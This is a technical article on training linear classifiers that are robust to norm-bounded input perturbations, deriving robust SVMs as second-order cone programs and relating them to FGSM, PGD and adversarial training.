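# Second-order cone programming for training classifiers robust to norm-bounded input perturbations

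## What does it mean to train a classifier against worst-case inputs?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, to one of a fixed list of classes. Training chooses the function's parameters so that it gives the right labels on a set of known examples. Ordinary training uses each example exactly as recorded. Robust training also requires the classifier to give the right label at every point within a small fixed distance of each example. Checking the worst of those points is enough, because if the classifier labels that point correctly, it labels the others correctly too.

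For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, this requirement leads to a convex optimization problem, often a second-order cone program (SOCP), which standard software solves to a provable optimum. People who work with neural networks usually use adversarial training instead, which searches for damaging perturbations during training and fits the network to them. Both methods start from the same mathematical problem.

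### Linear classifiers and support vector machines

A linear classifier for two classes, +1 and −1, computes

sign(w·x + b),

where the input x is a list of d numbers, w is a list of d weights, w·x is the sum of their products and b is a constant offset. The inputs with w·x + b = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3 and a hyperplane in general. For an example x with true label y, the quantity

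m = y(w·x + b)

is the margin. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Dividing it by ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of the weights, gives the distance from x to the boundary (negative on the wrong side), and many authors call that distance the margin too. Take w = (3, −4), b = 0 and the input x = (1, 0.5) with label +1. The margin is 3 − 2 = 1, the weights have length 5, and so the input lies 0.2 from the boundary.

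A loss function turns the margin into a penalty that training can minimize. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin m reaches 1. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero. At m = −1, where the example is clearly misclassified, the hinge loss is 2 and the logistic loss is about 1.31. Neither loss increases as the margin grows, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also produces the largest loss.

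The support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the most room on either side. Its hard-margin form is

minimize ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i.

At the solution the nearest examples have margin exactly 1 and lie at distance 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so short weights mean a wide gap. No solution exists when the classes overlap. The soft-margin form therefore gives each example a slack variable ξᵢ, an amount by which it may fall short, and charges for it at a price C:

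minimize ½‖w‖₂² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The smallest slack ξᵢ that the constraints allow for an example equals its hinge loss, and an example with ξᵢ above 1 is misclassified. The soft-margin SVM therefore minimizes hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of the weight vector w.

### Three balls

A perturbation δ is a list of d numbers added to x. A norm measures its size, and all perturbations of size at most ρ form a ball of radius ρ. Three norms cover nearly all of the work on this subject, and for an image they permit quite different things:

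- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Every pixel may change at once, each by at most ρ.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Many pixels may shift slightly or a few may shift a lot, within a shared budget.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The whole budget may go into one pixel.

Even in two dimensions, the effect of a given radius depends heavily on the norm. With a radius of 0.2 around the input (1, 0.5) from above, the most damaging move in the ℓ1 ball raises the second coordinate to 0.7. This leaves a margin of 0.2, so the classification is still correct. In the ℓ2 ball, the worst point lies exactly on the decision boundary, with a margin of 0. In the ℓ∞ ball, both coordinates move by 0.2, to (0.8, 0.7), and the margin drops to −0.4. The difference between the norms grows with dimension. On an image of 784 pixels,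 a change of 0.1 in every pixel has ℓ∞ size 0.1, ℓ2 size 2.8 and ℓ1 size 78.4.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivated the ℓ∞ ball by the precision of image files. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier's output should not depend on differences too small for the file to record. Later experiments have used larger radii. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports training with ℓ∞ radii of 0.3 on MNIST (a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

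The worst perturbation in a ball can do far more damage than random noise, even when the noise is larger. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on a linear classifier of MNIST digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The researchers searched for the smallest ℓ2 changes that would make the classifier fail. An average change of 0.062 per pixel (root mean square) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, produced an error rate of only 5 percent.

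Suppose all d weights have the same absolute size a. Moving every pixel by ρ in a random direction changes w·x by around ρa√d, because most of the contributions cancel. Moving every pixel by ρ in its most harmful direction changes w·x by ρad, which for 784 pixels is about 28 times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point about high-dimensional linear models in general. This is why training with added random noise does little against a deliberate perturbation.

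### The min-max problem

Write θ for the parameters of a classifier (for a linear one, w and b) and L(θ, x, y) for its loss on one example. Training against the worst case means solving

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max { L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ρ }.

Every example has its own ball and its own worst perturbation, so the inner problem splits into n separate maximizations. The outer problem is to choose the parameters that minimize the average of those n maxima. The labels stay fixed, on the assumption that ρ is too small to change an input's true class. In practice, people often add a penalty on the size of the parameters, as in the SVM.

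Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the problem with an expectation over the population instead of an average over n examples. They valued this formulation because it guarantees that if the inner maximum is small at some input, no permitted perturbation of that input fools the classifier. With the hinge loss, a worst-case loss below 1 is small enough, because it means that the robust margin, the smallest margin anywhere in the ball, is positive.

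The guarantee depends on knowing the true inner maximum. This maximum has a closed form for a linear classifier, but for a neural network one generally has to search for it.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

An attack is an algorithm that searches the ball for a perturbation with high loss. The simplest one in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Near x the loss is roughly L(θ, x, y) + g·δ, where g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss rises as each input coordinate rises. Over an ℓ∞ ball, g·δ is largest when every coordinate moves by the full ρ in the direction of its own gradient entry. That gives

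x′ = x + ρ · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

In the two-dimensional example, the signs are (−1, +1) and the method gives (0.8, 0.7), the worst point found above. Linear classifiers of real images are also vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier with the logistic loss, to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6 percent on the original images and 99 percent on images perturbed by FGSM with ρ = 0.25.

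A neural network's loss can curve within the ball, and then a single long step may miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. For an ℓ∞ ball, Π clips each pixel to within ρ of its original value. For an ℓ2 ball, Π shrinks any displacement from x longer than ρ to length ρ, and the step normally follows the gradient divided by its length rather than the signs of the gradient. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the one-step version of this ℓ2 variant the "Fast Gradient L2" method. PGD can start at x or at a random point in the ball, and running it from several starting points lowers the risk of stopping at a poor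 local maximum.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Attack each one, using the current parameters θ.
3. Change θ by a gradient step that lowers the loss on the perturbed inputs.
4. Repeat with a new batch and fresh perturbations.

The fresh perturbations in step 4 are essential because those that fooled an earlier version of the model may not fool the current one. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the original and perturbed inputs equal weight. Adversarial training reduced their network's error rate on FGSM-perturbed MNIST digits from 89.4 percent after ordinary training to 17.9 percent. Mądry and colleagues trained on the perturbed inputs alone and used PGD to find them.

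The highest loss an attack finds may be below the true maximum. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every allowed perturbation. A stronger attack may lower the measured accuracy even if the classifier hasn't changed.

### Where cone programs fit among convex problems

A function is convex if the segment between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points. When a convex function is minimized over a convex set, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that finds no better point nearby in the set has found an optimal solution.

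The min-max problem for a linear classifier is convex in w and b. When the perturbations are fixed, the hinge or logistic loss is a convex function of w and b. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these functions over all permitted perturbations, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. This argument works for any set of perturbations, including those bounded in any norm. It fails for neural networks because their loss is not convex in the parameters even when the perturbations are fixed.

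Convexity can also fail if the perturbation helps the classifier. In *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty* (2004), Bi and Zhang proposed an SVM that moves each noisy input within its ball to wherever the classifier does best. They reasoned that a badly corrupted example should carry less weight. Their approach replaces the inner maximum with a minimum, and a minimum of convex functions need not be convex. This makes the general problem harder to solve than the worst-case one. Bi and Zhang solved it by alternating between the classifier and the perturbations, a procedure that may stop at a local optimum.

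Convex problems fall into standard classes, each with its own solvers. The table lists the four that matter for robust classification, from least to most general.

| Class | Objective | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program (LP) | Linear | Linear |
| Quadratic program (QP) | Convex quadratic | Linear |
| Second-order cone program (SOCP) | Linear | Linear, plus "the Euclidean norm of an affine expression is at most another affine expression" |
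| Semidefinite program (SDP) | Linear | A symmetric matrix with affine entries must have no negative eigenvalue |

An affine expression is a linear one plus a constant. A simple example of a second-order cone constraint is √(u² + v²) ≤ t. The point (u, v, t) = (3, 4, 5) satisfies it with equality, while (3, 4, 4) violates it. The points that satisfy the constraint form a convex, upright cone with its tip at the origin, which some authors call the ice-cream cone. If the inequality were reversed, the set would not be convex, because (3, 4, 5) and (−3, −4, 5) both satisfy √(u² + v²) ≥ t but their midpoint (0, 0, 5) does not.

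Lobo, Vandenberghe and colleagues (1998), in *Applications of second-order cone programming*, showed how linear programs, quadratic programs, SOCPs and SDPs nest. A linear program is an SOCP whose norms are all zero. A quadratic objective can be converted into a cone constraint by bounding the norm by an extra variable t and minimizing t. Any SOCP is also an SDP, but they advised against solving it as one because each iteration takes much more computation.

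The ordinary soft-margin SVM is a quadratic program. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, turned it into an SOCP by replacing the ½‖w‖₂² term in the objective with the constraint ‖w‖₂ ≤ W. The two versions have the same solution for suitable values of C and W. The SOCP version of the ordinary SVM has one cone constraint, whereas a robust SVM for ℓ2 balls or ellipsoids has one for every uncertain training example.

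### Two histories of one problem

Robust optimization took shape in the late 1990s, with engineering design among its main applications. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, studied problems whose data could lie anywhere in an uncertainty set and whose constraints had to hold in every case. In one example, they optimized a cantilever arm of thin bars for a single load. A stray force one tenth as large as that load could raise the arm's compliance, a measure of how far it gives way, more than 3,000-fold. A robust design removed this weakness and performed 0.24 percent worse under the main load. They also proved that a linear program with ellipsoidal uncertainty becomes a conic quadratic program, another name for an SOCP. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, attributed the surge of interest that followed to this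 work, to that of El Ghaoui and colleagues, and to the arrival of fast interior-point solvers. The approach was applied to classifiers a few years later. In 2004 Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola, in *A Second order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, replaced each incomplete record with an ellipsoid of plausible values and required the SVM constraint to hold throughout it. Shivaswamy and colleagues extended the method in 2006 from normally distributed inputs to any distribution with a known mean and covariance.

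The second history begins in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small to see could make accurate neural networks mislabel images. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The same images often fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so they were unlikely to be an accident of one training run. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, which was fast enough to run throughout training. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues expressed attack and defence together as the min-max problem and trained networks against PGD. Their best networks were still more than 89 percent accurate on MNIST and 46 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks the team tried. Theorists are still studying why adversarial examples exist, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

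The two groups wrote the problem down differently. In robust optimization the requirement is a constraint with a "for all" in it:

yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δ) + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for all δ in the ball.

The worst case can be written as a constraint that must hold for every perturbation δ in the norm ball or, as in adversarial training, as a maximum inside the loss. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the two formulations are equivalent, because the smallest slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 that satisfies the constraint for every δ is the largest hinge loss over the ball. Mądry and colleagues knew of this connection and traced formulations of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

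Robust optimization and deep learning use different tools for this problem. Requiring a constraint to hold for every perturbation δ imposes infinitely many ordinary constraints, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski observed that numerical solvers often cannot handle such problems, even convex ones. Researchers in robust optimization therefore look for uncertainty sets that let them eliminate δ by algebra, which leaves a finite convex program and a certified optimum. This is not generally possible for deep networks, so Mądry and colleagues searched for the worst δ with projected gradient descent (PGD). To check the search, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods will not find a much worse point, but they acknowledged that one could still exist.

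In *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024) began from the min-max problem of adversarial training and replaced its inner search with SVM-style margin conditions. They trained linear classifiers by linear programming and nonlinear ones by second-order cone programming, without generating adversarial examples.

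## How does a worst case over a ball become a second-order cone constraint?

For a linear classifier, a perturbation δ changes the margin y(w·x + b) by exactly y(w·δ), which does not depend on x or b. The worst perturbation of size at most ρ therefore lowers the margin by ρ times a norm of w. A few constraints can then replace the infinitely many needed to cover every δ in the ball.

### The dual norm and the robust margin

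The dual norm of w is the largest inner product that w can have with any vector of norm at most 1:

‖w‖∗ = max { w·u : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }.

Its value depends on the norm that limits u.

- For the ℓ2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that w·u ≤ ‖w‖₂‖u‖₂, with equality when u points along w. The dual of ℓ2 is therefore ℓ2 itself.
- For the ℓ∞ norm, each entry of u can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The best choice is the sign of the matching weight, which gives Σ|wⱼ|, the ℓ1 norm of w.
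- For the ℓ1 norm, the entries of u share a budget of 1. The best choice spends all of it on the weight of largest absolute size, which gives max|wⱼ|, the ℓ∞ norm of w.

The robust margin is the ordinary margin minus ρ times the dual norm:

min { y(w·(x + δ) + b) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ } = y(w·x + b) − ρ‖w‖∗.

To prove this, write the perturbation as δ = −yρu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. Every δ in the ball has this form, because y is +1 or −1 and the ball is symmetric about its centre. The change in the margin is then y(w·δ) = −ρ(w·u), since y² = 1. The maximum of w·u is ‖w‖∗ by definition, so the margin falls by at most ρ‖w‖∗, and the worst perturbation is −yρu for any u that attains the maximum. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, state the result for ℓp balls, where the dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

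For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and the input x = (1, 0.5) with label +1 and radius 0.2, the ordinary margin is 3 + 2 = 5.

| Ball | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Perturbed input | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | (−0.12, −0.16) | (0.88, 0.34) | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | (−0.2, −0.2) | (0.8, 0.3) | 5 − 1.4 = 3.6 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, −0.2) | (1, 0.3) | 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 |

Evaluating the classifier at the perturbed inputs confirms the last column. In the ℓ2 case, 3 × 0.88 + 4 × 0.34 = 4. The weights (3, −4) from the previous section have the same three norms, so the same deductions explain the margins found there. The formula also gives the smallest radius at which an attack can reach the boundary: the ordinary margin divided by the dual norm. In the example, this radius is 1 for the ℓ2 ball, about 0.71 for ℓ∞ and 1.25 for ℓ1.

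The worst perturbation depends on the weights and the label but not on the input, so all examples with the same label and radius move by the same vector. In the ℓ∞ ball that vector is −yρ·sign(w), which is the FGSM step when the loss is logistic. A single FGSM step therefore finds the worst case for a linear classifier with two classes.

### Moving the maximum inside the loss

Training needs the worst loss in the ball, which occurs at the smallest margin if the loss h never increases as the margin grows. Let m(δ) be the margin at x + δ and let m₀ be its smallest value in the ball. Every m(δ) is at least m₀, so every h(m(δ)) is at most h(m₀), and the worst perturbation attains that value. Hence

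max h(m(δ)) = h(min m(δ)) = h(y(w·x + b) − ρ‖w‖∗).

Khim and Loh prove the first equality for any two-class classifier that outputs a score. It doesn't require convexity, and only the second equality requires the classifier to be linear.

The worst-case hinge loss is therefore max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ρ‖w‖∗), and the worst-case logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ρ‖w‖∗)). Both are convex in w and b.

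When a loss also penalizes large margins, the smallest margin may not give the worst case. The squared loss (1 − m)² is zero at m = 1 and grows in both directions. In the example with the ℓ2 ball, the margin ranges from 4 to 6. The squared loss is 9 at the smallest margin and 25 at the largest, even though the perturbation that produces the largest margin makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. The worst case for this loss is (|1 − m| + ρ‖w‖∗)², where m is the unperturbed margin.

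### The robust SVM as a cone program

For ℓ2 balls, the robust SVM requires yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δ) + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρᵢ. The smallest value of the left side is the robust margin, so a single constraint can replace the whole family:

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ρᵢ‖w‖₂ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

This is the robust counterpart of the original constraint, and it no longer contains δ. When the slack ξᵢ is zero, dividing by ‖w‖₂ shows that the example must lie at least ρᵢ + 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, compared with 1/‖w‖₂ for the ordinary SVM.

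Rearranged as ρᵢ‖w‖₂ ≤ yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1 + ξᵢ, each constraint is a second-order cone constraint, and there is one for every example. All of them contain the same norm, however. A single extra variable t can stand in for it, which gives the robust SVM in full:

minimize ½‖w‖₂² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ρᵢt ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ t.

The constraint ‖w‖₂ ≤ t allows t to exceed the norm, but lowering t to ‖w‖₂ leaves the objective unchanged and only loosens the margin constraints. The two problems therefore have the same optimal value and the same optimal classifiers.

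All the examples now share one cone. With 1,000 images of 784 pixels, the direct version has 1,000 cones of 785 entries each, while the shared version has one such cone and 1,000 linear margin constraints. The examples can share a cone even when their radii ρᵢ differ, but not when their uncertainty sets are ellipsoids of different shapes, because each shape requires a different norm of w.

The square in the objective still has to become a cone constraint. Woolnough, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Optimization and Data Classification for Characterization of Huntington Disease Onset*, replace ‖w‖₂² with a new variable μ and add the constraint

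‖(w, (1 − μ)/2)‖₂ ≤ (1 + μ)/2.

Squaring both sides and cancelling leaves ‖w‖₂² ≤ μ. For w = (3, 4) and μ = 25, the left side before squaring is the length of (3, 4, −12), which is 13, and the right side is 26/2 = 13. Many solvers accept a quadratic objective and do this conversion internally.

*Maximum margin classifiers with noisy data* (2005) reported that linear or second-order cone programming can train an SVM when bounded perturbations affect the inputs. More recent papers often credit this robust SVM to Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, but Xu et al. attributed the version with a separate uncertainty set for each example to earlier work, including that of Shivaswamy and Bhattacharyya.

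### The dual problem

Every convex minimization problem has a Lagrangian dual, a maximization problem whose feasible points give lower bounds on the original problem's minimum. Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, derived the dual of the robust SVM. This dual shows which training examples determine the classifier.

The derivation attaches a nonnegative multiplier, a price for violation, to each constraint: αᵢ to the margin constraint of example i, μᵢ to ξᵢ ≥ 0 (this μᵢ has nothing to do with the μ above), and γ to the cone. Adding the priced violations to the objective gives the Lagrangian

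½‖w‖₂² + C Σ ξᵢ + Σ αᵢ(1 − ξᵢ − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ρᵢt) − Σ μᵢξᵢ + γ(‖w‖₂ − t).

At any point that satisfies the constraints, the added terms are zero or negative. The minimum of the Lagrangian over all w, b, ξ and t is therefore never above the optimum of the robust SVM. To find that minimum, write v = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and s = Σ αᵢρᵢ and collect terms:

Σ αᵢ + (½‖w‖₂² − v·w + γ‖w‖₂) − b Σ αᵢyᵢ + t(s − γ) + Σ ξᵢ(C − αᵢ − μᵢ).

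The variables b, t and ξᵢ appear only in linear terms. If one of their coefficients were not zero, the minimum would be minus infinity and the bound would be useless. Three conditions follow:

- Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, from b.
- γ = s, from t.
- αᵢ + μᵢ = C, from ξᵢ. Since μᵢ cannot be negative, αᵢ lies between 0 and C.

Only the bracket with w remains. Among all vectors w of a given length τ, the one that points along v makes the bracket smallest, with the value ½τ² − (‖v‖₂ − s)τ. The best length is τ = ‖v‖₂ − s if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Substituting it gives the dual problem:

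maximize Σ αᵢ − ½ (max{0, ‖Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ‖₂ − Σ αᵢρᵢ})²

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

When every ρᵢ is zero, this is the dual of the ordinary SVM. Nguyen and colleagues omit b, and therefore the condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, on the grounds that a constant feature added to each input can replace b. This slightly changes the model because the offset then counts towards ‖w‖₂, as if an attacker could also perturb the constant feature.

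The weights follow from the optimal multipliers. If ‖v‖₂ is greater than s, then

w = (1 − s/‖v‖₂) v,

and otherwise w = 0, in which case the classifier gives every input the same label. This happens when the balls are too large for any boundary to be worth its cost. The formula for w has a simple interpretation. Moving each example to its worst position, xᵢ − yᵢρᵢw/‖w‖₂, and then adding up αᵢyᵢ times the moved examples gives exactly the same w. The robust SVM thus combines examples as the ordinary SVM does, but uses their worst positions.

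The best lower bound equals the optimum of the robust SVM. A sufficient condition for this, known as Slater's condition, is that some point satisfies every constraint strictly. Setting w = 0, b = 0, t = 1 and making all the slacks large is enough. At the optimum, a constraint with a positive multiplier must then hold with equality, so each αᵢ reveals where the ball of example i lies:

- αᵢ = 0: the robust margin is at least 1. The whole ball lies on or beyond the margin hyperplane, where yᵢ(w·x + b) = 1, and deleting the example leaves the solution optimal.
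- αᵢ between 0 and C: the robust margin is exactly 1. The ball touches the margin hyperplane from the correct side.
- αᵢ = C: the robust margin is at most 1. Except in the borderline case of equality, part of the ball falls short of the hyperplane and the example pays for slack.

An example with αᵢ = C can still be classified correctly. If its robust margin is 0.5, for instance, every point in its ball gets the right label. Nguyen and colleagues use these relations to discard examples before training ends.

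In a one-dimensional example, the inputs are 2 with label +1 and −2 with label −1, the radius is 0.5, and C = 1. The worst positions are 1.5 and −1.5, so the smallest weight that gives them margin 1 is w = 2/3, with b = 0. The ordinary SVM would choose 1/2. In the dual, both multipliers equal α, so ‖v‖₂ = 4α, s = α and the objective is 2α − 4.5α². Its maximum is at α = 2/9, where the weight is 3α = 2/3 and the dual objective is 2/9. The robust SVM's objective, ½(2/3)², is also 2/9. An inexact dual solution still gives a lower bound. At α = 0.2 the dual objective is 0.22, so no classifier can have an objective below 0.22, and the objective at w = 2/3 is within 0.003 of that bound. Solvers use this gap between the two objectives to certify their answers.

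### Which balls need a cone

Of the three balls, only the ℓ2 ball needs a second-order cone for its robust margin. Linear constraints can express the dual norms of the other two, as the table shows for the hinge loss and the usual ½‖w‖₂² penalty.

| Ball | Norm in the margin constraint | How to write it | Problem class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ‖w‖₂ | ‖w‖₂ ≤ t | Second-order cone program |
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁ | −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every j, and Σ uⱼ ≤ t | Quadratic program |
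| ℓ1 | ‖w‖∞ | −t ≤ wⱼ ≤ t for every j | Quadratic program |

In the ℓ∞ case, the extra variables uⱼ reduce the number of linear inequalities needed to express ‖w‖₁ ≤ t from 2ᵈ, one for each pattern of signs, to 2d + 1. All the examples share these 2d + 1 inequalities.

The type of program depends on the penalty as well as the ball. If ‖w‖₁ replaces ½‖w‖₂² in the objective, the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 cases become linear programs. With the squared penalty, Woolnough and colleagues first write the ℓ∞ case as an SOCP by expressing the penalty as a cone constraint, then as a quadratic program by splitting w into positive and negative parts. Both descriptions are correct, since convex quadratic programs are special cases of SOCPs.

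The logistic loss needs another kind of cone, whichever ball limits the perturbation. Let zᵢ be a variable that must be at least the worst-case logistic loss of example i, and let mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b). Taking exponentials and dividing by exp(zᵢ) turns the requirement into

exp(−zᵢ) + exp(ρᵢt − mᵢ − zᵢ) ≤ 1.

Two more variables bound the two exponentials, and the sum of these variables must not exceed 1. Requiring the exponential of one affine expression to be at most another affine expression is an exponential-cone constraint. Second-order cones cannot represent it exactly, because they can represent only sets described by polynomial inequalities, and the graph of the exponential is not such a set. In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) derived an exponential-cone form of robust logistic regression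 and solved it with the commercial solver MOSEK. For an ℓ2 ball, the problem also contains the shared second-order cone.

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses the shared variable t with the logistic loss to make the objective smooth. A norm has a kink at zero, which slows down gradient methods, so the paper moves the norm out of the loss and into a constraint on t.

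### More than two classes

A linear classifier for K classes has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each class and predicts the class with the highest score w_k·x + b_k. For an example of class y, the margin over a rival class k is the difference between their scores:

(w_y − w_k)·x + b_y − b_k.

This is the margin of a two-class classifier with weights w_y − w_k, so its smallest value over the ball follows from the same formula. The multiclass hinge loss depends only on the rival with the smallest margin. An attacker who wants to maximize it can find the best perturbation against each rival separately and then pick the most damaging one. The robust constraints are therefore

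(w_y − w_k)·x + b_y − b_k − ρ‖w_y − w_k‖∗ ≥ 1 − ξ for every k other than y.

For an ℓ2 ball, each pair of classes needs only one cone constraint, because ‖w_y − w_k‖₂ is the same whichever of the two is the true class. A classifier for ten digits therefore has 45 cone constraints, regardless of the number of examples, plus nine linear margin constraints per example. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls, all the constraints are linear.

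*Second-Order Cone Programming Formulations for Robust Multiclass Classification* (Zhong and Fukushima, 2007) extended cone programming to problems with several classes. Maldonado (2019) cited it as the only paper on the subject. *A Robust Twin Parametric Margin Support Vector Machine for Multiclass Classification* (2023) applies the dual-norm argument to another multiclass SVM, whose robust version is also an SOCP for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets.

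The same formula measures robust accuracy exactly. If all K − 1 robust margins of a test input are positive, no perturbation in the ball changes its label. If one of them is negative, the worst perturbation for that rival class changes the label. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) proved that searching over one rival class at a time is also correct for neural networks, but each search then relies on an attack that may miss the worst point.

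### Why softmax cross-entropy has no such formula

Neural networks usually train with softmax cross-entropy, which for K classes is

log(1 + Σ exp(−m_k)),

where m_k is the margin over rival k and the sum runs over all the rivals. With two classes there is a single rival, and the expression is the logistic loss. With three or more, the loss depends on several margins at once, and one perturbation has to serve against all of them. The direction that hurts most against one rival may help against another, so the maximum no longer passes inside the loss.

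Even for a linear classifier, the highest cross-entropy and the lowest margin can occur at different points. Robey and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the true class is the first and the ℓ2 radius is 0.8. The unperturbed scores are 1, 0 and 0. The perturbation that maximizes the cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It lowers the first score to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0, so the prediction is still correct, with a loss of about 0.97. The perturbation that minimizes the margin is about (0.57, 0.57), which has the same size. It produces scores of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier chooses the third class, although the loss is only about 0.92.

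Replacing each margin with its own robust margin still gives an upper bound:

log(1 + Σ exp(−m_k + ρ‖w_y − w_k‖∗)).

This bound is convex in the weights, and a solver can minimize it with exponential cones. It overestimates the worst-case loss because it allows a different perturbation against each rival class. In the example, both robust margins are 1 − 0.8√2, or about −0.13, so the bound is about 1.19, while the true maximum is 0.97.

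The exact worst case can sometimes be easy to compute even without a formula. For fixed weights, cross-entropy is a convex function of the perturbation, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. An ℓ1 ball in 784 dimensions has 1,568 corners, so a computer can try them all. Training against all of them is still a convex problem, with 1,568 copies of every image. This approach fails for the ℓ∞ ball, which has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and for the ℓ2 ball, which has none.

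Chassein and Goerigk's *Robust Geometric Programming is co-NP hard* suggests that no general shortcut exists. They studied constraints on the worst case of a sum of exponentials, the same kind of expression as in cross-entropy. In their construction, checking the constraint amounts to deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, a well-known hard problem. However, the proof does not settle the matter for plain norm balls, because their uncertainty set is a box cut by a hyperplane.

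### Keeping pixels in their valid range

Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so a perturbation that makes a black pixel darker does not produce a valid image. Many attacks therefore search only the part of the ball that lies in the valid range, as Robey and colleagues do. The formula for the robust margin uses the full ball. Its guarantee still holds, because the ball contains every valid perturbation, but it may be more pessimistic than necessary.

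For w = (−3, 4) and b = 2, the input (1, 0.5) with label +1 has a margin of 1. The worst perturbation in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.2 is (0.12, −0.16), which would raise the first pixel to 1.12, and the formula gives a robust margin of 0. If the first pixel must stay at or below 1, the worst perturbation instead lowers the second pixel by 0.2, and the true robust margin is 0.2.

For an ℓ∞ ball, the correction adds little computation. The valid part of the ball is still a box, in which each pixel j can independently decrease by at most min(ρ, xⱼ) and increase by at most min(ρ, 1 − xⱼ). We can split each weight into a positive and a negative part, and the robust margin then subtracts a weighted sum of these parts, with the pixel limits as coefficients. All examples share the split, so the constraints remain linear and no example needs its own variables.

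The ℓ2 ball loses its shared cone. Its intersection with the pixel range has a different shape around every image, so each example needs two vectors pᵢ and qᵢ with nonnegative entries and its own bound tᵢ. With **1** for the vector of ones, the constraints for example i are

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ρᵢtᵢ − pᵢ·(**1** − xᵢ) − qᵢ·xᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ‖yᵢw + pᵢ − qᵢ‖₂ ≤ tᵢ.

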